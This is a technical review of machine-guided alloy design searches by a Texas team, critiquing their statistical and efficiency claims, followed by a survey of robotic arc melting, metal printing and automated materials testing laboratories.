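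On average, the high-energy alloys had higher strength ratios, contrary to the idea behind the two separate searches, which was that low fault energy should help a metal harden as it stretches. The low-energy alloys had higher yield strength and hardness. How far an alloy stretched before breaking had no apparent link to its fault energy. The predicted energies were so uncertain that it is hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or many alloys were in the wrong group.

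### Alloys that CALPHAD wrongly passed

Eight of the 80 alloys failed to meet the requirements, although all eight had passed the CALPHAD filter. Four contained the sigma phase and were brittle. They were the hardest alloys in the search, at 4.3 to 6.0 GPa, and each contained at least 35 at.% vanadium and chromium combined. Two more contained L1₂, a version of the FCC structure in which different elements occupy fixed places. One alloy, with 75 at.% iron, was BCC. The last had the right structure but broke without stretching.

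CALPHAD's prediction for the iron-rich alloy may have been correct. The filter required an FCC structure above 700 °C, and iron-rich alloys often change structure when cooled to room temperature, as pure iron does.

One of the L1₂ alloys looks like a good material, with a tensile strength of 1,325 MPa and a stretch of 21%. The team excluded it because they wanted only single-phase alloys. The nickel alloys in jet-engine turbine blades get much of their strength from small L1₂ particles, so the same rule would reject some of the most useful heat-resistant alloys.

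### The claims for the first search

Hastings and colleagues say they found their Pareto set by exploring only 0.15% of the feasible design space. That figure is 80 divided by 53,124, the number of mixtures before filtering. Only 2,437 alloys passed the filter, and 80 is about 3.3% of those.

Neither percentage is a good measure of efficiency, because both depend on the grid's step size. With steps of 2.5 at.% instead of 5, there would be about 1.2 million mixtures, and the same 80 alloys would be 0.0065% of them, even though the search would be no better.

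Hastings and colleagues also compared the two searches with random picking. They counted 14 Pareto alloys out of 40 in one search and 15 out of 40 in the other. For three properties, they estimated that 40 random picks would include an average of (ln 40)²/2 = 6.8 Pareto alloys. They calculated that the chance of getting 14 or more at random was about 0.5%, and the chance of getting 15 or more was about 0.16%.

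However, their formula is an approximation for very large samples, and 40 is not large. If the three properties are independent, the exact average is

E = ½[(Σ 1/i)² + Σ 1/i²] = ½(4.28² + 1.62) ≈ 10.0

with both sums running from i = 1 to 40. Putting 10 into the same calculation raises the two probabilities to about 13% and 8%, so neither count is very surprising on its own. The properties may not be independent either. When one property tends to fall as another rises, more alloys end up in the Pareto set no matter who picks them.

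A more basic problem with counting Pareto alloys is that a large set isn't necessarily a good one. If the software had found a single alloy that beat all the others on every measure, the count would have dropped to one.

None of the team's three searches included a control batch of alloys, either picked at random from the filtered list or chosen by a metallurgist. The team instead used computer simulations and probability estimates to compare its results with random picking. The omission is understandable because a control batch costs as much as a real one, but it means that nobody has measured how much faster the software is than a competent person.

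### Two rounds of refractory alloys

The second search is closer to the foundry's purpose. Paramore, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Shot Optimization of Compositionally Complex Refractory Alloys*, describe alloys of titanium, vanadium, niobium, molybdenum, hafnium, tantalum and tungsten. They imagined a hypothetical part that gets very hot and has to survive violent shaking or acceleration. A heavy part puts more stress on itself when it accelerates, so they set two goals, a high ratio of hardness to density and a high ratio of stiffness to density.

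There are about 9.37 million mixtures of the seven metals at steps of 2.5 at.%. The team dropped all the seven-metal alloys, which would have taken longest to make, and limited tungsten and molybdenum. Tungsten melts near vanadium's boiling point, so it is hard to melt tungsten without losing some vanadium. The team cut the list to 97,940 by filtering on calculated phase, density, freezing range and melting point, and by removing a few sparsely filled families of alloys. It then chose 1,000 well-spread representatives from the list. The first 24 alloys were a varied selection from the 1,000, and the software used their measurements to choose another 24.

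The hypervolume grew by 54% between the two rounds. If the reference point is zero, a 24% improvement in both properties would produce the same increase. Ten of the 24 second-round alloys beat every first-round alloy on both properties.

This search was the clearest success of the three. If the two batches had been equally good on average, the ten best alloys on either property would all come from the second batch only about 0.03% of the time. So the software learned something useful from 24 measurements, despite starting with no information about how composition affects hardness or stiffness.

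A person might have done at least as well. Pure molybdenum has about five times the stiffness of hafnium for its density, which anyone can look up. A metallurgist might well have left out the hafnium and used as much molybdenum as the rules allowed. The first batch was easy to beat because it was deliberately chosen without using such knowledge, with an alloy from each of 24 combinations of metals.

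The search also left out the properties that usually cause trouble in refractory alloys. Paramore and colleagues tested small samples by indentation at room temperature, but did not pull the alloys to see whether they were brittle or test them at high temperatures.

The furnace work went less smoothly than with the nickel alloys. In the first round, the measured compositions typically missed the target by about 3 at.%, more than one grid step. This did little harm because the software learned from the measured compositions, not the intended ones. The second round came much closer to the target. By checking three alloys with a slower but more reliable chemical method, Paramore and colleagues also found that one of the two microscopes used to check compositions gave wrong readings. They suspect that its detector could not separate tantalum from tungsten, or niobium from molybdenum. Some samples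 contained pores or particles of hafnium oxide, which were probably too small to affect the results much.

### The BRAVE search

For the BRAVE search, the team returned to FCC alloys and added manganese and copper to the original six metals. It made 48 alloys in three rounds of 16. The team wanted an alloy with five properties: high yield strength, a high ratio of tensile to yield strength, the ability to stretch a long way before reaching its peak load, much greater hardness under a sudden blow than under slow pressure, and the ability to stop a projectile.

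The team tested the alloys' resistance to projectiles only in simulation. For each alloy, it modelled a rigid 10 mm ball hitting a 17 mm thick target at 500 metres per second, using the strength it had measured in slow and fast tests. The simulation used the same density and elastic stiffness for every alloy and did not allow the metal to crack. As a result, the two alloys with the lowest simulated penetration both contained the sigma phase. One of them had stretched by only 14% in the tensile test, and a real impact might well shatter it. However, the team excluded both alloys from the data that guided the search.

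The simulated depth was also strongly correlated with yield strength (−0.94), so the fifth goal largely duplicated the first. The ratio of fast to slow hardness added little either, since it varied only between 1.09 and 1.22.

| Round | Sigma phase | Failed in manufacturing | Total failures | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 16 | 658 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 16 | 818 (+24.2%) |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 of 16 | 856 (+4.7%) |

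By the end, 21 of the 33 single-phase alloys were in the Pareto set. With five goals, an alloy can easily be the best at some combination of them, so being in the set doesn't mean much.

The best individual values improved only modestly after the first round, whose alloys the team had chosen for variety. Among single-phase alloys, the highest yield strength rose from 410 to 449 MPa, and the longest stretch from 49% to 56%. The lowest simulated penetration fell from 2.56 to 2.44 mm. The highest strength ratio in the search, 4.53, came from the first round. Combinations of properties improved more. The 449 MPa alloy, from the third round, stretched by 48%, compared with 41% for the strongest first-round alloy.

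Mulukutla and colleagues put the cost of a round at several thousand dollars for materials, instruments and staff. That is a few hundred dollars for each of the 16 alloys, which seems low if it includes all of the students' time, but they give no breakdown. Fifteen alloys passed in the first round and only seven in the third, so a usable alloy may have cost about twice as much by then. The increase is probably smaller, because an alloy that cracks early does not go through the later tests.

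### A strong group and a ductile group

The search found two kinds of good alloy. The strong ones contain 20 to 24 at.% vanadium and at least 36 at.% nickel, with little chromium and no copper. The strongest is 60 at.% nickel and 24 at.% vanadium, with 4 at.% each of aluminium, chromium, manganese and iron. It reached a tensile strength of 1,476 MPa and stretched by 50%. By the handbook definition, its strength is about 980 MPa, still good for such a ductile metal.

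The ductile group has less vanadium (8 to 12 at.%) and about 16 at.% manganese. One of these alloys stretched by 56% and reached 1,220 MPa. Mulukutla and colleagues suspect that manganese lowers the stacking fault energy and encourages twinning, but they did not look for twins in the deformed metal. They also write that none of the top alloys contained copper, though the two ductile alloys they single out each contain 4 at.% copper.

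The measurements confirmed that vanadium strengthens these alloys but makes them more likely to fail. Among the 30 single-phase alloys with usable tensile tests, the correlation between vanadium content and yield strength was 0.84. But 11 of the 15 alloys with at least 16 at.% vanadium failed, compared with four of the 33 with less.

In the third round, a small change in composition was enough to produce the sigma phase. The strongest single-phase alloy has 24 at.% vanadium, 60 at.% nickel and 4 at.% chromium, and it stretched by 50%. Another alloy has 52 at.% nickel and 12 at.% chromium, with the same amount of vanadium and nearly the same amounts of the other elements. It formed the sigma phase, and its yield strength was higher, at 719 MPa, but it stretched by only 14%.

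The three strongest alloys had 24 at.% vanadium, as did three alloys that failed because they formed sigma phase. The failures had either 12 at.% chromium or 16 at.% manganese, while the strongest alloys had no more than 4 at.% chromium and 8 at.% manganese. At this vanadium level, the outcome seems to have depended on the other metals, so Mulukutla and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the six alloys share "the same compositional point".

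### Did the software learn to avoid failures?

The sigma phase appeared in about the same share of the alloys checked in the second round (five of 16, or 31%) and the third (three of ten, or 30%). Another six alloys in the third round broke during rolling before anyone could check their phases. The main evidence for BRAVE's risk model is that sigma failures fell from five to three while the software kept choosing alloys rich in vanadium, but that comparison doesn't account for the smaller number of alloys checked in the third round.

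Even if the fall was real, it would have two possible causes, because after the second round the team also switched to a newer CALPHAD database and required alloys to be FCC at 950 °C as well as 700 °C. When the team tested the new database against the alloys from the first two rounds, its calculations for 700 °C failed to flag two alloys that had formed sigma and wrongly rejected five good ones.

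The rolling failures are the bigger problem because the risk model does not cover them. Mulukutla and colleagues think tiny vanadium-rich particles may have made some of the alloys brittle, and they plan to extend the model to such failures.

The team also argues that a strict filter would have excluded the vanadium-rich region after the second round, and that the two strongest alloys would never have been made. That depends on the filter. By the team's own count, about 100 of the alloys that passed CALPHAD are in that region, so a plain CALPHAD filter would not have excluded it. Only a rule banning all high-vanadium alloys would have done so, and the team did not test one.

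### The claims for BRAVE

Mulukutla and colleagues say they explored 0.12% of the feasible space, but this counts only the 33 alloys that turned out to be single-phase. The team made 48 alloys, which is 0.18% of the 27,240 in the space. The lower figure is an odd measure of effort because it leaves out 15 alloys the team also had to make, and each additional failure would make the search look more efficient.

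The team also calculates that 33 random picks would include four or more alloys from the strong region only 6.5 times in a million. The arithmetic is right, but the team drew the region's boundaries after seeing where the strong alloys were. The result does show that the software was not picking at random, but that is an easy test to pass. A harder test would compare its picks with those from a simple rule, such as "add as much vanadium as the FCC structure allows". The first search had already linked vanadium to hardness, so a metallurgist could have started with that rule.

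Mulukutla and colleagues report that every single-phase BRAVE alloy with a usable tensile test had a higher strength ratio than the best alloy of the first search. The lowest ratio was 3.07, compared with 2.93 for that earlier alloy. They attribute the improvement to better starting information in the model, the two extra metals and a better choice of goals.

These cannot be the main reasons. All 14 of the first-round alloys with tensile results were already above 2.93, and the team had picked that round for variety, before the optimisation began. Moreover, the first search had already made alloys very similar to two of BRAVE's strongest:

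| Search | Intended composition (at.%) | Yield strength (MPa) | Tensile strength (MPa) | Stretch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 Ni, 25 V, 25 Co, 10 Fe, 5 Cr | 614 | 1,311 | 37% | 2.13 |
| BRAVE | 36 Ni, 24 V, 24 Co, 8 Fe, 4 Cr, 4 Mn | 432 | 1,447 | 49% | 3.35 |
| First | 55 Ni, 25 V, 10 Co, 5 Fe, 5 Al | 669 | 1,164 | 26% | 1.74 |
| BRAVE | 52 Ni, 24 V, 8 Co, 4 Fe, 4 Al, 8 Mn | 449 | 1,463 | 48% | 3.26 |

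Such large differences are more likely to come from the processing than from a few percent of manganese. In the first search, the team forged the metal hot and let it cool slowly. For BRAVE, it rolled the metal cold and then reheated it so that new, softer grains could grow. Soft grains give a low yield strength and leave more room for hardening, which raises the ratio. The same pairs also cast doubt on the statement that the strong group was unattainable with six metals.

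If this is right, a change in rolling and heating improved the strength ratio more than the software did in either search. The software could not have found that improvement because it only chose compositions. Even within BRAVE, grain sizes varied from 10 to 35 micrometres, and some single-phase alloys gave poor results because the new grains had not fully formed. Mulukutla and colleagues recognise this and want to include the microstructure in future searches.

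### What people did by hand

The team's manual work in these searches included loading the furnace, rolling the metal and preparing the samples. In the first two BRAVE rounds, they mounted each sample individually for polishing, in batches of eight, and some were crooked enough to disturb the hardness tests. For the third round, they glued 16 or more samples to a single metal plate. A machine polished the samples, and scripts measured the dents from the hardness tests in microscope images. The team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for some of the data analysis.

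People also made many of the decisions. They chose the metals and the goals, set an upper limit for each metal, decided which results were too unreliable to use, and changed the CALPHAD database during BRAVE. They stopped BRAVE after three rounds because of how many alloys they could process, and the results do not show whether a fourth round would have added much.

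## How robots can weigh, melt and shape the metal

Once the software has chosen a batch, the laboratory has to turn each recipe into a solid, uniform piece of metal, big enough to cut up for several tests. The foundry's robots would have to carry out the Texas team's manual procedure or find a substitute for it. The settings differed between the team's three searches:

| Step | First search | Refractory search | BRAVE |
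|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each ingot | 30 g | 8 g | 35 g |
| Flips and remelts | 7 | At least 5 | 10 |
| Homogenization | 1,150 °C for 24 h | 1,925 °C for 24 h | 950–1,150 °C for 24 h |
| Shaping | Hot forging, about 65% thinner | None | Cold rolling, about 60% thinner |
| Last heating | None | None | 950 °C for 30 min, then water |

### From pure elements to an ingot

Take BRAVE's strongest alloy, with 60 at.% nickel, 24 at.% vanadium and 4 at.% each of aluminium, chromium, manganese and iron. A balance measures grams, so someone first has to convert the recipe from atoms to mass. For an ingot of mass M, the mass of element i is

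mᵢ = M xᵢAᵢ / Σ xⱼAⱼ

where A is the atomic weight. A 35 g ingot needs 22.40 g of nickel, 7.78 g of vanadium, 1.42 g of iron, 1.40 g of manganese, 1.32 g of chromium and 0.69 g of aluminium. An error of 0.01 g in the aluminium would change its share by only 0.06 at.%, so weighing is tedious but not especially delicate.

The pieces go into a hollow in a copper crucible. The University of Birmingham's *Arc melting alloys* recommends placing the metals that melt easily under the others, so that less of them evaporates. The operator pumps out the air, lets in argon, which doesn't react with the metals, and strikes an electric arc from a tungsten electrode. The arc first melts a getter, a spare piece of a metal such as titanium that absorbs leftover oxygen, and then melts the alloy. Copper melts at only 1,085 °C, but cooling water keeps the crucible solid.

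The cold crucible also chills the underside of the ingot, which may stay solid while the top is liquid. This could leave lumps of unmixed metal at the bottom, so the team flips the ingot and melts it again, up to ten times.

The more volatile metals can also evaporate during each melt. Manganese boils at about 2,060 °C, only 150 °C above the melting point of vanadium, and the arc is much hotter than either. Mulukutla and colleagues found that alloys with more than 20 at.% manganese lost enough of it to leave pores and unwanted phases. They weighed the ingots during processing and reprocessed any that had lost more than 0.5% of their mass.

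For a 35 g ingot the limit is 0.175 g. If the example alloy lost that much manganese, it would end up with 3.5 at.% manganese instead of 4. If it lost that much aluminium, whose atoms are half as heavy, the aluminium would fall to 3.0 at.%. The balance can't show which metal escaped, so the team also has to measure the ingot's composition. In BRAVE, 99% of the measured amounts were within 1 at.% of the target, compared with 90% in the first search.

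### Heating, shaping and cutting

An ingot is still uneven after ten melts. The first crystals to freeze are branching shapes called dendrites, which usually contain more of the metals with high melting points, and the liquid between the branches freezes last, with more of the others. Homogenization evens this out by keeping the solid metal hot for long enough that its atoms can move from one region to the other. The time needed is roughly

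t ≈ L²/D

where L is the distance and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how readily atoms move. To cover 20 micrometres in 24 hours, D has to be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m²/s. It rises steeply with temperature, so the furnace should be as hot as possible without melting the alloy. For BRAVE, the team set the temperature according to the point at which each alloy should start to melt.

The metal then needs mechanical work to break up its coarse cast grains and close some of the pores. In the first search, Hastings and colleagues wrapped each ingot in stainless-steel foil with bits of titanium to catch oxygen. They heated the ingot to 1,150 °C for half an hour, then squashed it with one stroke of a press. For BRAVE, the team wrapped the rolled metal in the same kind of package, reheated it and dropped it into water, because slow cooling could have allowed a second phase to appear.

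Finally, a machine cuts the flattened ingot with sparks from a thin wire, which puts almost no force on the metal. Each ingot gives about four tensile specimens, 26 mm long with a narrow middle section of 8 mm, and a few small blocks for hardness tests and microscopy. Someone grinds the ends of the tensile specimens flat and drills holes for the pins that hold them during the test.

### Why refractory alloys are harder

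Paramore and colleagues kept tungsten below 15 at.% because vanadium boils at about 3,410 °C, slightly below tungsten's melting point. Titanium boils at an even lower temperature, about 3,290 °C. The team set the same limit for molybdenum, which forms oxides that evaporate. One way to avoid boiling the vanadium is to melt the tungsten with niobium first, since niobium boils above 4,700 °C. The resulting alloy melts at a lower temperature than tungsten, so the vanadium can then be added. A robot could do this, but it would need an extra melting stage and a way to add metal to a half-finished ingot.

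Oxygen is also harder to keep out. The team emptied the chamber and refilled it with argon three times, then melted titanium to absorb the remaining oxygen. Hafnium attracts oxygen more strongly than any other metal in the search, which explains the oxide particles in some of the samples.

The heat treatment is also more demanding. The refractory alloys had calculated melting points above 2,330 °C, and the team homogenized them at 1,925 °C. In absolute temperature, that is about 85% of the lowest melting point, roughly the same fraction as 1,150 °C is for a nickel alloy that melts at 1,400 °C. But stainless-steel foil and the nickel alloys themselves would melt at 1,925 °C. Ceramic crucibles are poorly suited to the melting step because they react with some alloys and the furnaces that use them typically reach only about 2,000 °C.

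Paramore and colleagues melted nine buttons at a time, homogenized them and cut them into thin discs without forging them. The discs are enough for indentation tests but don't show how a worked piece behaves. Forging would be difficult because a piece at 1,925 °C radiates nearly six times as much heat as one at 1,150 °C. It would cool quickly on its way to the press, and its heat could soften ordinary steel tools. Many refractory alloys are also too brittle to roll cold.

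A melting temperature of 3,000 °C is easy to reach by comparison. The Henry Royce Institute's *Arc Melter* describes a furnace in Sheffield that goes above 3,000 °C and melts up to 200 g. According to UC Irvine's *Buehler Mini Arc-Melter MAM-1E*, outsiders can use a small machine rated to 3,500 °C for $31 an hour. The foundry's 3,000 °C probably refers to melting, in which case the new part would be the robots around the furnace.

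### AlloyBot

A group led by Sebastian Kube at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has already built a machine, AlloyBot, with a robot arm that travels between a weighing station and an arc melter. *AlloyBot* (Selvaraj, Boonpetch and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of videos of the machine at work.

The arm sets out a clean copper crucible and puts a cup on the scale. A rotating disc inside a dispenser releases metal pellets one at a time, and the machine can also add wire. When the cup holds the right mass, the arm tips the metal into the crucible and starts on the next element. Once all the elements are in, the arm takes the crucible to a load lock, a small chamber with one door to the room and another to the furnace. The load lock keeps air out of the melting chamber, and a second mechanism carries the crucible inside. After each melt, a scoop pushes the solid button of metal up against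 the crucible wall until it falls over, ready for the next melt.

AlloyBot can move and switch on each of its four electrodes independently, which presumably heats the metal more evenly than a single arc. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which licenses the university's inventions, also lists a shield against evaporated metal and an exchangeable crucible that makes automatic cleaning easier. WARF's *ARC MELTING APPARATUS AND APPROACH* emphasises high-temperature materials among the alloys the apparatus can make.

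Selvaraj and colleagues give prices for 29 elements, from aluminium to tungsten. The machine probably can't melt all of them equally well. Zinc boils at 907 °C and magnesium at about 1,090 °C, so much of either would evaporate under an arc. The group's demonstration alloys are a better guide to what it can melt. They include the common aircraft alloy Ti-6Al-4V, a zirconium-copper alloy, and a refractory alloy of titanium, zirconium, hafnium, niobium and tantalum in equal parts.

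The group says that AlloyBot's alloys are within 1 at.% of the intended composition. AlloyBot weighs the metals much more accurately than that. The masses that Selvaraj and colleagues list for the refractory alloy imply that every element was within about 0.02 at.% of the 20 at.% target. With pellets alone, the largest error would have been about 0.4 at.%. Wire is expensive (five cubic centimetres of vanadium cost $173 as pellets and $6,013 as wire), so a laboratory that only needs to be within 1 at.% might do without it. The two alloys with aluminium received 0.5 to 0.8 at.% more of it than their nominal recipes specify, perhaps to make up for evaporation.

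The raw materials also bring in oxygen. The refractory alloy contained at least 324 parts per million of oxygen by weight, according to the suppliers' certificates, and about two-thirds of it came from the zirconium. The certificate for the titanium pellets gave 240 parts per million, but the group measured 750. This raised its estimate for Ti-6Al-4V from 220 to 673 parts per million, which is still well within the usual limit of 2,000. A cleaner furnace would not have removed this oxygen, so a laboratory also needs to check its raw materials.

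In a 2026 conference abstract, Selvaraj and colleagues put AlloyBot's capacity at more than 100 alloys a week, or about one every 100 minutes if it runs day and night. The Texas students averaged five or six a week, but they also had to process and test their alloys, while AlloyBot's figure covers only making the ingots. Selvaraj and colleagues write that the machine "homogenizes" the alloys, which probably means that it remelts them repeatedly, not that it heats them in a furnace for a day. The machine can also suck the molten alloy into a mould, which could reduce the shaping needed later.

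The later steps are still largely plans. *Kube earns inaugural ARPA-E IGNIITE Director's Award* (Daley, June 2026) describes a platform that would make 100 alloys a week, examine their microstructure and test their strength "if successful". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bringing the AlloyBot Self-Driving Laboratory to Life* also describes the link between experiments, simulations and AI as future work, which will start with tungsten alloys for fusion reactors. Until then, people have to move the metal from the melter to the other instruments and decide what to make next. The US energy research agency ARPA-E has awarded the project $750,000, so the foundry's $2 million could plausibly pay for a melter of this kind with some money left over.

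### The Japanese and Los Alamos melters

Researchers at NIMS in Japan automated the same steps on a much smaller scale. *Orchestration of Heterogeneous Experimental Machines via ROS2 for Automated Bulk Intermetallic Synthesis* (Wang, Terashima and Takano, 2025) describes a machine that makes half-gram samples from up to 20 ingredients. A robot arm slides along a straight track between the store, a balance and the furnace. It fits a separate dispensing head for each ingredient, so one metal doesn't contaminate the next.

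The pieces of metal have to be about 1 mm across. Fine powder clogs the dispenser and scatters when the arc strikes it, while pieces larger than 2 mm don't fit through the hole. The samples are so small that even a 1 mm grain of vanadium, which weighs about 3 mg, makes up 0.6% of the total weight, and a grain of tungsten that size about 2%. AlloyBot can use larger pieces because its published samples weigh between 11 and 24 g.

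The Japanese machine opens its furnace chamber for each sample instead of using a load lock, so the researchers made the chamber as small as they could. The machine pumps it out and refills it with argon four times in under three and a half minutes. The arc starts on a piece of zirconium to capture oxygen, then moves to the sample along a programmed path. A motorised flipper turns the sample between melts, and the arm weighs the finished product.

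Much of the work went into getting machines from different manufacturers to work together. Wang and colleagues used ROS2, a free software framework that lets the programs controlling each machine exchange messages. The user supplies a text file of commands. Machines whose commands are on the same line work at the same time, and the next line starts when they have all finished. For example, the pump can empty the chamber while the arm moves to the balance. Running machines at the same time saved more time for alloys with more ingredients. The system is automated but not self-driving, because the software doesn't choose the alloys.

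The team tested the machine by making three samples of V₃Ge, a compound of vanadium and germanium that loses all electrical resistance at about 6 kelvin. The three gave nearly identical results, with no clear sign of other phases. This is good evidence that the machine works consistently, at least for a two-element compound. Half a gram is more than enough for measuring superconductivity but too little for even one of the Texas team's tensile specimens.

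Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has a third system. *Searching for superior materials* (Laird, 2024) described a plan by the materials scientist Saryu Fensin to melt two elements together, form a thimble-sized pellet and have a robot arm put it into a testing machine, with the aim of cutting the time for each alloy from hours to minutes. By February 2026 the laboratory was offering its automated melter for licensing. The Department of Energy's *TECHNOLOGY LICENSING OPPORTUNITY* (2026) describes a robot arm that measures out, moves and melts the ingredients in a continuous loop, and rates the technology at readiness level 6–7 out of 9, which usually means a working prototype. The notice lists greater speed and consistency as benefits but gives no numbers for either, so it is hard to compare the system with the other two.

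### Printing the metal instead

A laboratory could also skip the ingot and print the sample. In powder bed fusion, a machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts a pattern in it with a laser and repeats until the piece is complete. WARF's *WEIGHING APPARATUS, AUTONOMOUS MATERIAL SYNTHESIS SYSTEM AND METHODS THEREFOR* describes a second Wisconsin invention, which mixes metal powders in different ratios and prints many alloys without a user. In directed energy deposition, the machine feeds metal into a small pool that a laser keeps molten. Lab Manager's *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* reports on a Toronto laboratory that uses this method. The Texas team may also be interested in printing, since the "Dust-To-Product" foundry it proposed in 2023 included a metal printer.

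Printing suits robots because the sample can come out close to its final shape. It also gives a finer microstructure. A laser melts a spot perhaps a tenth of a millimetre across, which can cool at about a million degrees a second, while an arc-melted button might cool at a hundred. Dendrite spacing shrinks roughly with the cube root of the cooling rate, so it would be about 20 times smaller in the printed metal. Homogenization time depends on the square of this spacing, so a printed piece might need only a few minutes where a button needs a day. This assumes the powders melted completely, which is doubtful for tungsten.

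Fast cooling can also keep brittle phases such as sigma from forming, and it leaves many dislocations, which strengthen the metal. But each new layer reheats the ones below, and the grains often grow in long columns through many layers, so the metal's strength may depend on the direction in which it is pulled. Uneven heating also leaves stresses that can crack the piece. Forging and recrystallization usually give more compact grains and remove most of the dendrite pattern.

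If the foundry printed its samples, it could reject an alloy that cracks under the laser but forges well, or favour one whose strength comes mostly from fast cooling. Its measurements would be most useful to companies that also print their parts. The team could not simply add them to its existing data on forged and rolled alloys, because the software would attribute the effects of processing to composition. Powder also has an oxygen problem, because oxygen collects on the surface of the metal and grains 50 micrometres across have 60 times the surface area of the same mass of 3 mm pellets.

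### Steps without a published robot

By early December 2026, searches had found no published system in which robots take a new alloy from the melter through homogenization, forging or rolling, and cutting into tensile specimens. The furnaces, presses and wire cutters can mostly run by themselves once someone has loaded them. The missing part is automated handling between steps, such as wrapping an ingot in foil, lining it up in a press and clamping the flattened metal for cutting.

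Robots can handle hot metal. *Progress toward autonomous experimental systems for alloy development* (2019) recounts that General Motors used the first industrial robot to move hot die castings. A factory makes the same part over and over, but in alloy research each ingot may spread differently under the press, and some crack, as six did when the team rolled BRAVE's third batch. A robot would have to detect the crack and decide whether enough sound metal remained for a specimen. It would also have to work quickly, because a bare 30 g ingot at 1,150 °C loses roughly 10 to 20 °C a second by radiation alone.

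Cutting is closer to being solved. MTEC's *Automated high speed metallographic system* (2019) lists a patent for a robot arm with a saw and stations for mounting and polishing, but these prepare samples for the microscope, not for tensile tests. For ARM-MIP, the larger national facility, Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M to build self-driving laboratory for metals, open to researchers nationwide* (2026) describes plans for robots that melt, shape and heat-treat alloys. The facility will vary how hot the metal gets, how fast it cools and how the machines work it, but the article does not explain how the robots will load the furnaces or presses.

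## How robots can test the metal, and where automated results go wrong

The laboratory first has to check what it has made, because some metal may have evaporated in the furnace and the phases may differ from those CALPHAD predicted. It then measures the properties the search is about, such as strength. Robots can already do much of this testing very quickly, but interpreting the results without a person has proved harder.

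### Composition and phases

To find the composition, an instrument hits the metal with electrons or X-rays, which knock electrons out of the inner shells of the atoms. Other electrons drop into the gaps, and each atom gives off X-rays whose energies depend on the element. For metals such as iron and nickel, the main energy is roughly

E ≈ 10.2 eV × (Z − 1)²

where Z is the number of protons in the nucleus. This gives 6.4 keV for iron (Z = 26) and 6.9 keV for cobalt (Z = 27), which a detector can easily tell apart. But each element also has weaker lines. Vanadium has one at 5.43 keV, almost on top of chromium's main line at 5.41 keV, so software has to estimate how much of the signal comes from vanadium and subtract it. A mistake here would matter for the Texas team's alloys, because both metals promote the sigma phase.

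An electron beam probes only the top micrometre or so and needs a flat, clean surface. Light elements such as oxygen are hard to measure with either kind of beam because they emit weak X-rays that air absorbs. This is a serious limitation for refractory alloys, since small amounts of oxygen can make them brittle.

The composition does not reveal the phases, which the laboratory finds by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ where

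λ = 2d sin θ

In a cubic crystal whose structure repeats every distance a, the spacings between atomic planes are d = a/√N, where N is a whole number. An FCC metal gives peaks for N = 3, 4, 8 and 11, and a BCC metal for 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the spacing of the peaks identifies the structure. The sigma phase gives a more complicated pattern of peaks. A typical laboratory instrument can miss a phase that makes up less than one or two percent of the metal.

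Diffraction needs little polishing, but sample preparation can still change the result. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an alloy of palladium, copper and germanium that had a BCC-like structure when measured on a cut face and an FCC structure after being ground to powder. The heavy deformation caused by grinding may have changed the crystal structure.

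### Grains, hardness and strength

An electron microscope can map the grains in a metal by electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD). The beam scans a tilted sample, and the electrons that bounce back form a pattern that shows which way the crystal points at each spot. Hastings and colleagues used this method in the first Texas search. The electrons come from a very thin surface layer, so any damage left by grinding blurs the pattern. Different alloys need different polishing recipes, and nobody knows the right one for a new alloy in advance. The map also covers only the surface, which may differ from the metal inside.

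In nanoindentation, the machine records the force on a diamond tip and how deep it sinks. Hardness is the maximum force divided by the contact area, and for the usual three-sided tip

H = P / A, with A ≈ 24.5h²

where h is the contact depth. If a force of 100 millinewtons, about the weight of a 10 g coin, gives a contact depth of 1.4 micrometres, the hardness is about 2.1 GPa. The dent is then some 10 micrometres wide, about the size of the smaller grains in the BRAVE alloys. One dent would therefore test only a grain or two, and a laboratory needs many dents for a fair average. Scratches and a tilted or loosely held sample also spoil the measurement.

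A tensile test pulls a specimen until it breaks. The machine records the force and the change in length, and the resulting curve gives the yield strength, tensile strength and ductility. No other common test gives all three as directly, but the tensile test is also the most difficult to automate because each specimen must be cut, smoothed and aligned. A pore or a rough edge can break the specimen early and make a ductile alloy look brittle. Each specimen can be tested only once, at one temperature and one speed.

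### A sample's path through AIMD-L

Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore has automated several of these measurements in its Artificial Intelligence in Materials Design Laboratory (AIMD-L). This academic laboratory is also relevant to the foundry's claim to be the first of its kind. *AIMD-L* (Hufnagel, Addepalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the machines and a demonstration on copper-titanium alloys. The work received money from the Army Research Laboratory, as did two of the Texas searches, and focuses on how metals behave under sudden impact.

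A sample is usually a foil 40 mm square and 0.1 to 0.4 mm thick. It sits in a frame that is open on both sides and carries a QR code. A robot arm puts the frame on a plastic puck, and a conveyor belt with room for 225 frames takes it around the laboratory. The laboratory has six arms, each with a suction gripper and a code reader. Two work at the laser station. The other four each serve one station, for X-rays, indentation, surface profiling, and a spare station for future instruments.

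At the X-ray station, the arm passes the frame through a safety door to a smaller robot inside. This robot holds the foil in a beam a quarter of a millimetre wide and moves it to measure different spots. The beam goes through the foil, so the surface needs little or no preparation. Recording a pattern good enough to identify the phases can take as little as one second. The beam also makes the atoms give off their own X-rays, which are used to measure the composition of the same spot, though this usually takes longer. The station works in air and cannot reliably measure elements lighter than magnesium, so it would not detect oxygen or carbon.

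At the laser station, an arm stacks the foil behind a glass plate with a thin sheet of aluminium glued to it. A laser pulse vaporises the glue behind a disc 1.5 mm across, which flies into the foil at 100 to 2,000 metres per second. A second optical system measures how fast the back of the foil moves. From this, software calculates the stress at which the shock starts to deform the metal permanently (the Hugoniot elastic limit). The shock then reflects off the back surface and pulls the metal apart from inside. The tension needed to do this is called the spall strength, and the standard estimate is

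σ ≈ ½ρcΔu

where ρ is the density, c the speed of sound in the metal, and Δu the drop in the speed of the back surface as the metal tears. For copper, a drop of 100 metres per second gives about 1.8 GPa. Each stack has 25 discs, so the machine can fire 25 shots at one foil before the arm has to replace it.

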